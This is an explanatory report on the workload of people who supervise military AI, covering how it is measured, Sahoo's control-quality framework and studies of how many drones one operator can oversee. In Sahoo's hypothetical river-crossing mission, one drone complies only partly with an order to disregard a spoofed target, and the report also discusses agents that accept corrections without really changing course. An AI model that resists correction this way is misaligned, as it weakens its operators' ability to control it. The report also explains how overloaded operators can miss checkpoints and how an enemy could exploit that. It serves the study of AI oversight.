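# Cognitive load on people who supervise military AI, and whether AI can take over routine monitoring

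## What does supervising military AI involve, and how is mental workload measured?

Armed forces use AI to steer vehicles, find targets in sensor data and draft plans, and they assign people to supervise it. An operator is the person who supervises such a system during use, whether a pilot, an analyst, a watchstander or a commander. Watching, checking and correcting the system all take attention. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades trying to measure how much attention a job takes and how much a person has available.

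The sensor operator on a US Air Force drone crew controls the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. Aviation Today (2017) followed such a crew through a shift. Intelligence staff brief the crew on the day's mission, and the crew members discuss how they slept and how stressed they are. At the ground control station, the outgoing crew gives a last brief and hands over one seat at a time, sensor operator first, while the mission continues. After that, the work is mostly watching a building or a village for a person of interest, and following that person with the drone if they appear. Troops on the ground reach the crew by phone, radio and text chat. The crew works 10 to 12 hours a day, much of it spent watching a scene where nothing happens and remembering what it looked like an hour earlier.

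### From controlling to supervising

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for a system, monitors it and steps in, while the system carries out the work itself. The engineer Thomas Sheridan defined it in 1992 as people programming a computer from time to time and continually receiving information from it, while the computer runs the control loop on its own. For example, an operator exercises supervisory control by giving a drone a list of waypoints and watching it fly them, but not by flying it with the stick. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes the view of the psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues that automation increasingly moves operators from flying to watching, however good the displays are.

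Military policy sorts these arrangements by the person's role in the machine's decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the American categories, which are based on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A weapon has a human *in the loop* if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes some fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target a person has picked. A weapon has a human *on the loop* if it can pick and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. If the human is *out of the loop*, the weapon needs no human action after someone switches it on. The distinction between in and on the loop also applies to systems that are not weapons. The operator either approves each action before it happens or watches the actions and can stop them.

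These two jobs place different demands on a person. An in-the-loop system waits for its operator, so a slow operator delays it, whereas an on-the-loop system carries on unless the operator intervenes, so inattention has the same effect as approval. The directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they too can select and engage targets without further input. An on-the-loop weapon differs from an out-of-the-loop one only if its operator is paying attention, understands the situation and has time to act.

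In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory use "on the loop" and "supervisory control" to mean the same thing, but warn that describing control as a loop oversimplifies it. They write that real-time supervision may be impossible when an enemy cuts the communications link, when a point-defence weapon has to fire faster than a person can react, or when there are more systems than people can watch or more information than they can take in. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, for how long and in what ways the system may act. These arguments are about meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and authority to direct the use of force and to answer for it.

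### Vehicles, recommendations and agents

What the operator has to track depends heavily on what the system does. Policy writers often blur the differences between systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the labels "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic".

Autonomous vehicles and weapons move or shoot in the physical world. The US Navy's Task Force 59, set up in 2021, is working towards a network of uncrewed boats to watch the waters around the Gulf. Marine Link reports that the plan is for software to filter out normal activity and alert operators when something looks out of place. The operator of such a boat mostly needs to know about the machine and its surroundings, such as where the boat is, whether its sensors work, and whether a shape on the camera is a fishing vessel.

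A decision-support system recommends targets or plans, which have no effect outside the screen until a person acts on them. The best-documented case is Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands use for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieces together the operator's steps. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one. In the same interface, the operator selects a box, sees which strike assets are in the area, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches its effects.

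Formally, that operator is in the loop throughout. But the software has already selected which objects get a box from everything arriving through 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and a person may never see an object without one. The number of people has also shrunk. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are less demanding than war, but if the ratio is even roughly right, each person now handles many times more of the cell's output. Training for the job is also short. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes instructors preparing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators in 2026.

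The loop terms also fit decision support poorly, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

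An AI agent plans and takes a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, sensors and other software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a naval task group's shared picture of surrounding vessels and aircraft. The agent chooses which sensors to query, updates the picture and carries it over from one watch to the next. When one drone crew relieves another, the outgoing crew can say what it saw and what it guessed. The officer taking over the naval watch inherits a current picture, but the agent's inferences from earlier observations are mixed in with the observations and not marked as inferences.

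The naval agent is a hypothetical example, but the Pentagon launched a related capability, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. Having operators approve every step such an agent takes would defeat its purpose, and a stop button helps only if they can tell when to press it. Richard and colleagues argue that operators therefore need a usable mental model of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends, along with the authority and time to intervene.

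### Workload and awareness

Mental workload, which many writers call cognitive load, is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and memory. The tightest limit is working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956, George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven items. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four, where an item can be a group of things that a person has learned to treat as one. A sensor operator who is following a truck, listening to the radio, keeping a second building in mind and writing a chat reply has little room for a fifth item. Training lets a person fit more into each item, which is one reason the same watch can exhaust a novice but leave a veteran comfortable.

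Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They say it arises from the task, the circumstances and the person together, so a task description alone isn't enough to determine it. Operators who think they are overloaded may drop tasks or lower their standards even when the objective demands are low.

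Situation awareness is distinct from mental workload. In a 1995 model, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a radar contact appears during a naval watch. At the first level, an officer knows that a small vessel is doing 25 knots on a certain bearing. At the second, the officer understands that it has left the shipping lane and turned towards the task group. At the third, the officer expects it to come within weapons range in ten minutes and sees that a decision has to be made before then. A display can provide almost all of the first level without giving the officer the other two.

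### How researchers measure workload

The commonest method is to ask. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Hart's group developed in the 1980s, and NASA lists command workstations and supervisory control among the settings where people have used it. The operator rates a task on six scales, each running from 0 to 100. Then come the weights. The six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, so the weights always add up to 15. The NASA manual then multiplies each rating $r_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the results and divides by 15:

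$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

The table gives invented figures for one officer on two watches. Both watches use the same weights, which the manual allows when two versions of a task load a person in similar ways.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Weight | Hectic watch | Quiet watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 4 | 70 | 20 |
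| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Effort | How hard the work was, mentally and physically | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| Frustration | From content and relaxed to irritated and stressed | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| **Weighted score** | | **15** | **66** | **14** |

For the hectic watch, the sum is 280 + 0 + 400 + 80 + 180 + 50 = 990, and 990 divided by 15 is 66. A plain average of the same six ratings would be 52. The weighted score is higher because it gives more weight to time pressure, which was this officer's main problem. It is less clear whether the weights are worth the extra effort. According to MeasuringU, many researchers skip them, and studies comparing the two versions disagree about which is more sensitive. The paper *Weight watchers* also criticizes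 the pairwise method for giving operators no direct way to mark two scales as equally important.

Self-ratings also have more basic problems. People rate their workload from memory, after the experience has passed, and there is no true value to check their ratings against. Two officers may both score 66 even though one was rushed and the other was frightened. Hart and Staveland acknowledge these problems, but they also found that people who disagree about absolute numbers rank tasks in much the same order. The index is therefore safer for comparing two control station designs than for judging whether a score of 66 is too high. Relying on memory may be less of a problem if people can watch a replay. The NASA manual reports that in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory-control simulation, ratings people gave while watching a replay agreed closely with those they gave at the time.

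A secondary task measures workload without relying on the operator's own rating. The researcher gives the operator a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and times the responses. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. For a drone crew, the researcher can use routine chat messages instead of adding an artificial task. However, the extra task can interfere with the main job, and some operators will ignore it. It also detects load only on the mental resources it shares with the main job. Christopher Wickens's theory of multiple resources holds that people use partly separate resources for seeing, hearing and speaking, so an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may answer a spoken question promptly and seem less loaded than they are.

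Physiological measures run continuously and don't require the operator to answer questions. With mental effort, pupils tend to widen, heartbeats become more evenly spaced, and the pattern of electrical activity across the scalp changes. It is hard to know what caused a change, because pupils also respond to screen brightness, and hearts to fear, coffee and climbing a ladder. People also differ enough that a reading means little without that person's baseline.

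None of these instruments measures whether the operator knows what is going on. For example, an agent might have maintained the tactical picture during the quiet watch that scored 14, and misclassified a contact that the officer then missed. Unaware of the miss, the officer would rate performance as good, which helps keep the score low. If someone had pointed out the error before the questionnaire, the officer might have rated performance at 80, toward the poor end of the scale, and the score for the same watch would have risen to 23. Complacency can also lower the score, because the low end of the frustration scale describes a person who feels relaxed and even complacent.

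Richard and colleagues review research that found that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and leaves people worse at recovering when the automation fails. A fall in NASA-TLX workload scores alone therefore doesn't show whether an operator is well supported or has lost track of the situation. Endsley's method tests awareness directly. Researchers stop a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens, ask the operator where things are, what they mean and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. This works well in a laboratory, but nobody can pause live operations, so most of what researchers know about operators' awareness comes from simulators.

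## Which oversight and reporting tasks fall on the operator, and how do they add up?

Questionnaires and secondary tasks measure an operator's load once the work exists. Estimating the load in advance requires a list of oversight tasks, with how often each one arises and how long it takes. Oversight tasks are everything the operator must do to watch, check, authorise, correct and report on an AI system. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) provides much of this list. It proposes a governance framework for military AI agents and divides the duties among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, regulators and international bodies. The table below lists the duties that fall on operators and commanders, and adds the reporting that a chain of command asks for.

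| Source | What the operator does | What makes the task arrive |
|---|---|---|
| System | Reads alerts | A reading crosses a threshold |
| System | Approves, amends or rejects options | The system produces one |
| System | Settles a disagreement with the agent about the facts | The agent finds evidence against the operator's view |
| Governance rules | Confirms or corrects the agent's summary of its own state at a checkpoint | The clock, or a large change in that state |
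| Governance rules | Re-authorises an agent that has used up its allowance of hard-to-undo actions | The agent's actions |
| Governance rules | Sends control probes, small corrections that test whether an agent still responds | A schedule, or a falling score |
| Governance rules | Helps to reconstruct an incident | The score fell too low during the mission |
| Chain of command | Writes status reports, handover briefs and after-action reports | The clock, or the end of a watch or mission |
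| Chain of command | Keeps records of orders, taskings and interventions | Each order, tasking or intervention |

The operator controls few of the triggers in the right-hand column.

### Alerts and approvals

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that tracks which units are ready, worn down or free across a theatre of operations. It queries the logistics feeds itself, proposes new assignments to the commander without waiting for a request, and extends its recommendations to new units as they join the operation. A human staff can send up only as many proposals as it has time to write, which roughly limits how much the commander has to read, but the agent has no such limit. Richard and colleagues conclude that the system's production rate, rather than the size of the staff, determines how many items each officer has to monitor. The officer also has the least time to step in when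 the tempo of operations is highest.

Suppose an officer needs two minutes to judge a proposed reallocation, and so can handle 30 an hour. If the agent produces 45 an hour, either 15 of them wait or each one gets 80 seconds. You can't tell from the approval rate which is happening, because approvals rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues want units to count the rejections and record the reasons. That would help, but it would also add to the officer's work. They inferred their argument from how agents work and didn't test it on officers.

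Agent Network, the Pentagon's new set of scanning agents, is a current example. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options "within seconds". The department says that the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing and oversight. The workload depends on how many options an hour the agents produce and how many people read them, but the announcement gives neither number. Commanders may judge a well-presented option faster than a pile of raw reports, but nothing in the design requires them to judge it in seconds.

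The number of agents is also growing. Within six months of the launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, its users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026). Some of these only draft reports, so the total is a poor measure of how many agents are used in targeting. An intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The official, who wasn't part of the Agent Network programme, expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

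The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, part of the 2026 conflict with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Any candidates that people examined and rejected would add to that total. Nobody can calculate the workload per person without knowing how many reviewers shared the work.

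An organisation can also make an AI agent wait for human review. At Army Cyber Command, human operators check an agent's work on the network and retrain it before the pair moves on to its next task (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). If the operators are slow, the work is delayed but still gets checked. This arrangement will be harder to sustain as the number of agents grows. The responsible task force started with nearly a dozen people and has already mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, also talks of reducing the guardrails incrementally.

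### Six metrics and one score

Governance rules deliberately add work. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, argues that passive monitoring is insufficient and that supervisors need structured intervention and deliberate review. Sahoo's framework sets out this kind of requirement as a procedure.

Sahoo starts from six ways people can lose control of agents. An agent may misread an order, or accept a correction without really changing course. It may hold on to a false belief, or take many small steps that together can't be undone. It may drift from what the operator thinks it is doing. Agents in a group may also react to one another until nobody controls the group. Each failure has a metric that runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and all six require something from a person.

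| Metric | How Sahoo calculates it | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 1 minus the average distance between what test instructions meant and how the agent read them | Instructions with their intended meanings written out |
| Correction impact | The change in behaviour after a correction, divided by the intended change and scaled to a target | The size of the intended change |
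| Epistemic alignment | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, scaled to a maximum | The operator's confidence in each assessment |
| Irreversibility remaining | The unspent share of a budget for hard-to-undo actions | The budget and any top-up |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1 minus the time since the last successful checkpoint, as a share of a maximum | Confirmation at each checkpoint |
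| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that responded correctly to the latest probe and are behaving as ordered | Probes, and the orders to compare behaviour with |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

$$\mathrm{CQS}(t) = \min\big(n_1(t), n_2(t), \ldots, n_6(t)\big)$$

Sahoo takes the minimum on the grounds that control is only as good as its weakest dimension. If five metrics were at 1.0 and the sixth at 0.4, the average would be 0.9 but the minimum would be 0.4. The drawback for the operator is that any one low metric can pull down the score and create extra work, however high the other five are.

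Above 0.8, the mission continues with routine monitoring. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander makes checkpoints more frequent, sends more probes and actively reviews the dashboard. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions and must synchronise with the operator before each new sequence. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, and they need explicit authorisation for every action. Below 0.2, they carry out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces the tool restrictions, so the agent can't bypass them. However, each step down except the last gives the people involved more work.

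In Sahoo's worked example, an invented mission, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. At minute 23, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that leads three drones to believe a high-value target is near the crossing, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander reads the alert, increases the checkpoint frequency and probes the three drones. At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58. By minute 45, the commander has reset that drone's contested beliefs and verified the state of every drone, and the score is back up to 0.86. Because the score went below 0.6, a formal review follows the mission.

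The account leaves out at least one task, which is increasing the budget. The irreversibility metric was 0.71 at minute 33, and spent budget doesn't come back by itself. The overall score can't reach 0.86 unless that metric does too, so someone must have more than doubled the budget after minute 33. Because spent budget isn't restored automatically, there is also work to do on missions where nothing goes wrong. Once the agents have spent a fifth of the budget, the metric is down to 0.8 and the mission leaves the normal band. The separate low-budget alert comes only when the metric falls below 0.3, by which point the agents would already need permission for each action.

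### The operator's own confidence

The epistemic metric involves a kind of reporting that is easy to miss. Sahoo defines the underlying gap as

$$D = \max_{k}\,\lvert a_k - h_k \rvert$$

where, for each assessment $k$ in a set of key ones, $a_k$ is the agent's confidence and $h_k$ the operator's, both between 0 and 1. The agent produces its own figures continuously. The operator's figure is, in Sahoo's words, the "stated confidence", so the operator has to state one for every assessment in the set. Yet the duties that Sahoo lists for commanders under this heading are to override the agent when the two diverge and to report contaminated sources. Nobody has the job of entering the numbers.

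In the river mission, those numbers largely determined the score. The epistemic metric was the lowest of the six at minutes 23 and 28, so it produced both falls. The opening figures imply a maximum gap of 1, so the gap at minute 23 was 0.36. For example, the drones might have been 90% confident in the target and the operator only 54%.

The metric therefore works only if the operator's entries are both current and independent. Suppose new evidence raises a drone's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, but the operator is busy and leaves their own entry at 0.5. The metric falls to 0.6 although the drone is right. If the operator instead saves time by copying the drone's figure, the gap is zero, and the metric would not have revealed the false target at the river. Both shortcuts are more tempting when the operator is short of time. Making ten assessments every 15 minutes, at ten seconds each, would take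 11% of the operator's time, and ten seconds is not long to form an independent view.

Correction impact similarly requires somebody to say how large a change each correction should produce, because an order to "disregard the target" doesn't specify this. Software needs that number to calculate what share of the change the agent delivered.

### Reports to the chain of command

Superiors want to know what the agents did and who allowed it because, as Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an agent's share of the responsibility falls back on the commander. A person who is delegated a task also becomes answerable for it, but an agent has no career to lose and cannot have a guilty mind in law. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, proposes pilot units of ten people, with agents doing the rest of the work. Each unit would preserve its model versions, mission orders, agent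 taskings and human interventions. It would also report how many agents it has, under whose authority, for which missions and at what readiness, and how many subagents and taskings no human wrote.

This is an opinion piece, and Nichols's experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project, but the list is still a fair guide to what accountability would need. Software can log most of it automatically. It can record that an operator stopped an agent at 14:06, but only the operator may know why, and the operator has to write the reason down during the watch or remember it afterwards.

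Reporting continues well above the unit. Two of the Pentagon's most senior officials review the results of seven priority projects every month, including Agent Network, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). The review covers the programme rather than any one watch, but some of the figures have to come from the people using the system.

AI can take over part of the writing. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that operators can now generate after-action reports automatically. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a unit that used AI for staff work during a training rotation and found it most valuable in five planning functions. Under Army doctrine, the staff does supporting work, such as keeping estimates current and turning the commander's guidance into usable documents, while the commander frames the problem and accepts the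 risk. Generating a report automatically fits the staff's role. However, someone who was on watch still has to check the report, particularly where it explains why a person intervened. The time saved is the writing time minus the checking time, and neither the launch notice nor the article gives a figure for either.

### Adding up the hours

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time taken up by tasks that have arrived. If tasks of type $i$ arrive $\lambda_i$ times an hour and each takes $s_i$ hours to handle, then

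$$U = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i$$

The idea comes from queueing theory. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) describes a model of the operator as a single server. People can switch quickly between tasks, but they solve complex problems one at a time, so the rest have to wait. If the sum above exceeds 100%, work is arriving faster than one person can do it. Utilisation measured in an experiment can't exceed 100%, because it is the percentage of time that the operator is busy.

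Sahoo's drones have a checkpoint every 15 minutes. The paper doesn't say whether the formation sends one summary or eight, but it requires each member of a swarm to carry the individual mechanisms, so assume that each drone reports separately. Assume also that a check takes 60 seconds. The summary covers the drone's beliefs, its plan, its commitments, what has changed and what it will do next, so a minute allows 12 seconds for each. Eight drones reporting four times an hour make 32 checks:

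$$U = 32 \times \tfrac{60}{3600} = 0.53$$

Routine checkpoints alone would take up 53% of the operator's time. The framework calls for more frequent checkpoints when control weakens but doesn't specify how many more. If the commander doubles them to 64 an hour, they would take up 107% of the operator's time. These figures depend heavily on how long each check takes, assumed here to be 60 seconds. At 30 seconds, they fall to 27% and 53%, which one person might manage. At 90 seconds, they rise to 80% and 160%.

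How useful the remaining 47% of a normal hour is depends on when the drones report. If all eight report together, the operator spends eight minutes on checks and then has seven free, but the last drone waits seven minutes for its turn. If the reports are evenly spaced, one arrives every 112 seconds and the operator has less than a minute free between checks. The confidence entries described above take another 11% of the hour, and an hourly written report takes ten minutes, or 17%. These bring the total to 81%, which doesn't include responding to alerts or watching the river.

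In a simulation experiment with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that higher operator utilisation went with longer vehicle waits caused by inefficient attention (*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). An operator who is busy 80% of the time may therefore be slow to notice a new problem, despite being nominally free for the other 20%.

Utilisation also doesn't reflect how hard a task is or what else is happening at the time. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), participants recruited online monitored several small drones and rated their workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX. The median scores were 66 and 72.5 in the two simpler scenarios. When several events coincided and at least one drone failed to respond correctly, the medians were 86 and 84.5. The participants weren't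 trained operators, so the difference between scenarios is more informative than the absolute scores. It suggests that eight one-minute checks are more demanding in a crisis than on a quiet afternoon. Pairing each event with the drone's response to it reduced the overload somewhat, so improving a summary may help as much as shortening it.

### What happens after a missed check

Checkpoints alone would take 107% of the operator's time, so an operator who did nothing else would still miss four of the 64 each hour. An operator who also handled the confidence entries and the hourly report would have time for about 43. Under Sahoo's rules, a drone whose checkpoint goes unconfirmed is limited to reversible actions until it synchronises again, and its freshness metric keeps falling.

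How fast freshness falls depends on the maximum age for a checkpoint, which Sahoo leaves open. Suppose it is 75 minutes, the shortest value that keeps freshness from dropping below 0.8 during an ordinary 15-minute interval, and the least recently checked drone sets the metric for the formation. Freshness then falls to 0.6 when that drone has gone 30 minutes without a successful check, 0.4 after 45 minutes and 0.2 after an hour. This can happen without an adversary or malfunction if the operator falls behind on checks.

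Oversight increases as the score falls. Below 0.8, the operator gets extra checkpoints and probes. Below 0.6, agents must synchronise before each new sequence of actions, and somebody will have to take part in a review later. Below 0.4, every action needs a decision. Each step adds tasks to a queue that was already too long, which makes more missed checks likely and lowers the score again. This continues until an operator catches up or the drones go into their safe state. Drones in the safe state are still under control in the narrow sense, but nobody is watching the crossing.

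Some features of Sahoo's framework can limit the operator's workload. A single check on a drone restores its freshness at once, and restricted drones do less that needs approval. The commander sets the checkpoint interval and could lengthen it, or ask for one summary of all eight drones. In the river mission, control returns to normal within 22 minutes. But the mission is a hypothetical example in which the commander answers every alert, and it assigns no time to those answers.

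The loop follows from the framework's rules plus an assumption about people, and no experiment has shown it in operation. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) makes the same assumption in a mathematical model of an operator managing several drones. The more requests the operator has recently received, the more likely the operator is to ignore the next one. Workload in the model depends on an average over recent requests, so a burst still affects the operator after it ends. If real operators behave this way, an enemy could exploit it. Sahoo warns that an enemy might lower the score to force the drones into reduced autonomy, and an operator with no spare time would have more trouble getting them out of it.

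Sahoo lists operator load among the paper's key limitations and says that the combined demands of governance still need to be evaluated against human-factors research. Sahoo also suggests investigating a hierarchy in which AI handles routine monitoring.

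## How many systems can one person supervise?

The river-crossing example showed how busy eight drones would keep one operator. Robotics researchers often start instead by estimating how much attention one machine needs, then calculate how many machines a person can supervise before some have to wait. They call this number fan-out.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to get it back on track. Each machine therefore uses this share of the operator's time:

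$$\frac{IT}{NT + IT}$$

Fan-out is the number of machines whose shares add up to all of the operator's time:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While it searches, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of nine other drones and return just as the first one needs attention again. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is therefore 270/30 + 1 = 10, with each drone taking 10% of the operator's time.

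Under that schedule, the operator works every second and the drones need help strictly in turn. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, the same operator could supervise seven drones.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring it by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it makes progress. A simple robot gets stuck sooner in a field with more trees and rocks, so its fan-out is lower there. A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Halving a robot's speed delays its next encounter with an obstacle, but the robot gets less done. A robot that takes orders in formal logic might run alone for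 hours, but the gain disappears if each order takes hours to write. An AI agent could have a similar problem if it works alone for an hour and then leaves the operator an hour's worth of decisions to check.

Interaction time also tends to rise as an operator takes on more machines, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this recall time separately but couldn't, because their cursor records showed when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator had recalled its situation.

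### Delays that the basic formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT), the time a machine spends needing help before the operator attends to it:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds, the fan-out falls from 10 to 270/(30 + 60) + 1 = 4. Drones wait for two main reasons. Queueing delay occurs when several drones need help at once and the operator can deal with only one. Delay from lost situation awareness occurs when the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs help. Faster controls shorten the queue, but they don't help the operator notice a drone that needs help.

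The revised figure is a rough limit. With four drones, the operator does hands-on work for 120 seconds of each 360-second cycle, or a third of the time, but the formula treats all the waiting time as if it occupied the operator. It also counts some time twice, since one drone's queueing delay is time the operator spends working on another. Waiting time also changes with the number of drones, so a wait measured with four may not apply to ten. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

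In the experiment that measured the delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of them were officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The drones followed preplanned routes. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, made sure the drones armed and fired at the right targets, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with 13.

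Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. One group had a text table of the schedule, and another had the same information as a graphic timeline. A third group's timeline also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. In the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

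Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds of queueing and 82 seconds of interaction. Their share of the total rose from 63% in the easier session to 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% for the group whose computer fired automatically, and by as much as 67% with other types of automation.

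The operators who received recommendations struggled the most. They kept adjusting the schedule to remove busy periods that the computer had predicted, and failed to notice drones that needed help. Each group had three people, so the difference between groups could be partly chance. The method may also overstate lost awareness, because it counted an operator as unaware if a drone needed help and the operator wasn't doing anything. Someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it would also have been counted as unaware.

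Cummings and Mitchell also cite simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. However, the twelfth aircraft may not improve the team's performance. Olsen and Goodrich propose adding robots until performance stops improving, and treating the number reached at that point as the practical fan-out. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) built a model of the operator from a review of the research. In their model, each extra vehicle adds less to the mission than the one before, and eventually adding another makes the overall result worse.

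### One commander and a hundred robots

A field exercise in November 2021 involved many more systems. It was one team's final exercise in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms for fighting in cities. At Fort Campbell, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small ground robots and drones around a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the exercise in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

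The commander mostly gave the swarm jobs, such as surveying a building. Software could choose nearby vehicles with the right cameras or equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could start in stages. The opening plan on 16 November was meant to launch 91 physical vehicles but contained only eight jobs. The commander's task was therefore more like supervising eight groups than 91 separate machines, so the result is closer to those of the laboratory studies than it first appears.

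Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. The estimates ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or above counted as overload. Across 12 shifts and two commanders, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) were overloads, and none were low enough to count as underload.

The overloads came in bursts. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander therefore issued new orders to blocked vehicles early, rather than waiting as usual for them to get unstuck on their own. About 16% of the estimates in that period were overloads, compared with under 5% during the rest of the shift.

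The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, happened the next day, when very few vehicles were doing anything but the communications network kept failing as the commander tried to issue orders. Later in the same shift, the swarm was working and the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, yet the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other operators. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and revived drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. The targets carried printed codes that cameras could read easily, so the commanders rarely had to judge whether a drone had identified something correctly. Adams and colleagues expect that a less reliable recognition system might increase workload.

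Adams and colleagues also couldn't measure visual workload directly, because an eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset. They estimated it from an existing model of a person supervising one large drone. The 3% figure therefore relies on an assumption about what they expected to be a main source of load in this job. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical load, so the errors may go in both directions. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the weighted average of the estimates was 47. The study didn't test the commanders' situation awareness.

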